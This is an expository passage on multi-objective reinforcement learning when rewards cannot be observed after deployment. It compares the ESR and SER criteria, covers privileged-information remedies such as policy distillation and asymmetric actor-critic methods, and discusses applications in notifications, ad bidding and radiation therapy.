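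A designer who knows that rewards will be missing after deployment should therefore train the reward model first and use it while the agent learns. Vamplew and Foale describe this as using the model "rather than the true rewards" in training. Taken literally, this can fail, because the utility would then also be computed from the model's averages. Suppose the middle state offers a third action with reward (2,2). The model predicts that entering and taking this action gives a total of (4,4), for a utility of 4, so the agent enters. The true total is (6,2) or (2,6), so the utility is only 2. The policy should take the model's predictions as input, but the utility it learns from should be computed from the true rewards, which are still available during training.

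Even then, an average can hide something the agent needs. Suppose two routes lead to the same state, where the agent chooses between (2,2) and (1,5):

| Reward on the way | Average utility if it takes (2,2) | Average utility if it takes (1,5) |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) for certain | 4 | 3 |
| (4,0) or (0,4), equally likely | 2 | 3 |

The average accrued return is (2,2) on both routes, but the best action differs, so an agent that can't observe its rewards needs the whole distribution of its accrued return, not just the average. It could calculate this distribution by combining a model's predicted reward distributions for the moves it has made.

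### Why average rewards suit SER better

Under SER, luck in a single episode matters only through its effect on the average return. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argued in 2022 that, when rewards are random, an agent under SER should add up the expected rewards of its actions instead of the rewards it received. Such an agent already has a reward model during training and can keep it after deployment.

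In the example with the safe route, an agent under SER can enter and flip a coin in the middle state. Its average return is (4,4), which is better than (3,3), and it doesn't need to see any rewards. It does need the coin, because always choosing the same action gives an average return of (2,6) or (6,2), for an SER of 2.

But average rewards don't solve SER by themselves. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) tested a learner of this kind on Space Traders, in which a ship flies to another planet and back. On each leg, the agent chooses between a slow route that always succeeds, a faster one that succeeds 90% of the time and a teleporter that succeeds 85% of the time. The agent should find the fastest policy that completes at least 88% of trips. The best policy is to take the faster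 route out and the slow route back, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

The learner found this policy in 1 of 20 runs. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which steadies the estimates, all 20 runs settled on the slow route out and the faster route back, a round trip of 19.9 units. The reward for success comes only at the end, so at the second planet the average success reward accrued so far is zero, whichever route the ship took. The faster route back then seems safe enough. The agent does not account for a risky first leg having used up most of the permitted failures, because failed trips never reach the second planet. A version that also kept statistics on episodes that never reach the current state found the best policy in 15 of 20 runs.

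### Remedies from partially observed control

An agent that can't see its rewards can't see part of its augmented state. Researchers who study hidden states often assume that a simulator or extra sensors reveal them only during training, and call this privileged information. Vamplew and Foale propose treating the accrued return the same way. They suggest two families of methods from *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for future work, but their note contains no experiments.

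In policy distillation, the designer first trains an expert that sees the full state, then trains a student to imitate it using only the information available after deployment. Cai, Liu and colleagues prove that the student can remain worse than the best policy available to it, even with unlimited data, because the expert may act differently in situations that look the same to the student. This happens in the safe-route example. The expert always enters because it can earn 4. The student never sees it take the safe route, so it learns to enter too, then has to guess in the middle state and earns 2.

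The same paper shows that distillation is efficient if the previous hidden state, the action and the new observation determine the new hidden state. When the hidden part is the accrued return, this requires the state, action and next state to determine the reward. But an accurate reward model also loses nothing in that case, so the guarantee covers only problems that this simpler remedy can already handle.

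The designer trains an actor-critic method that gives the accrued return to the critic, as privileged information, but not to the policy. The critic can learn which action balances the totals, but the policy can't act on this, so entering earns the policy only 2 on average. Because the critic's values describe this policy rather than an expert's, training can steer the policy towards the safe route.

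Cai, Liu and colleagues warn that a critic given only the hidden state can bias the policy's updates, so the critic should see the agent's history as well. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) show that the critic can use any state-dependent privileged signal without biasing the updates. The accrued return should qualify, since it is part of the augmented state. In their experiments, well-chosen signals worked as well as or better than access to the full state.

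Cai, Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard hardness assumptions, the basic method can need more than a polynomial number of samples even though its updates are unbiased. Their faster version requires that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to different observations. This requirement fails when the accrued return is hidden, because the middle state looks the same after (4,0) and (0,4).

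Experiments have tested distillation, but with other kinds of hidden information. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three simulated bodies that learn to walk or run from a few recent observations. When the bodies moved deterministically, distillation did best on all three tasks, provided the expert corrected the student's own attempts. It also took less time. When Song and colleagues added random noise to the motors of two of the bodies, ordinary reinforcement learning gained the advantage as the noise increased.

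These results are probably weak evidence about accrued returns. A robot can often work out its speed from the next few images, but a reward it failed to observe may be impossible to infer from anything it sees later. In that case, it might help the robot to stop and weigh what it has collected. Distillation doesn't encourage this, because the expert is always given its totals and has no reason to check them.

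### Evidence from applications

No published work appears to test either remedy when the accrued return is hidden, or to report a deployed system that runs an ESR policy with the accrued return in its state.

The most similar systems are two commercial ones based on the decision transformer, a neural network that learns from recorded episodes which actions go with which future returns. In the original design, the operator sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. The result is the target minus the accrued return, so this agent also needs its rewards after deployment, even with a single objective.

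LinkedIn uses such a network to decide whether to send a user a notification. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system couldn't subtract the rewards because some clicks arrive only after the next decision is due. Instead, it predicts a range of likely returns from recent history and aims for the upper part of that range. In week-long tests on 2% of users, it raised sessions by 0.72% and sent 1.68% fewer notifications than the previous agent. A large system can therefore work with predictions when rewards are late. But the paper doesn't define a utility function over an episode's totals, so its results are not a test of ESR.

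*Generative Auto-Bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bidding agent that is scored on the total value of the advertising slots it wins in a bidding period, multiplied by a penalty if the cost per unit of value exceeds a limit. The score is therefore a nonlinear function of two totals, value and cost. During training, the remaining return is the final score minus the score so far, which equals the sum of the remaining utility-difference rewards. In simulated auctions with a strict penalty, an agent trained on the penalised score reached 33.5, while one trained on value alone reached 23.6.

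Gao and colleagues also ran a five-day live test against the agent then in use. Conversions rose by 8.0% in campaigns with only a budget and by 3.6% in campaigns that also had a cost limit. Real conversions were too sparse to train on, so the live version used the sum of predicted conversions as its return. Because that return is a plain sum, the gains are not evidence for training on a nonlinear utility.

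Mertens and colleagues suggest radiation therapy as a real problem where accumulated totals matter. Doctors spread the treatment over many sessions to spare the surrounding organs, but the total dose has to be high enough to kill the tumour. Before each session, an ESR policy would need as input the amount of radiation the tumour and the organs had already received.
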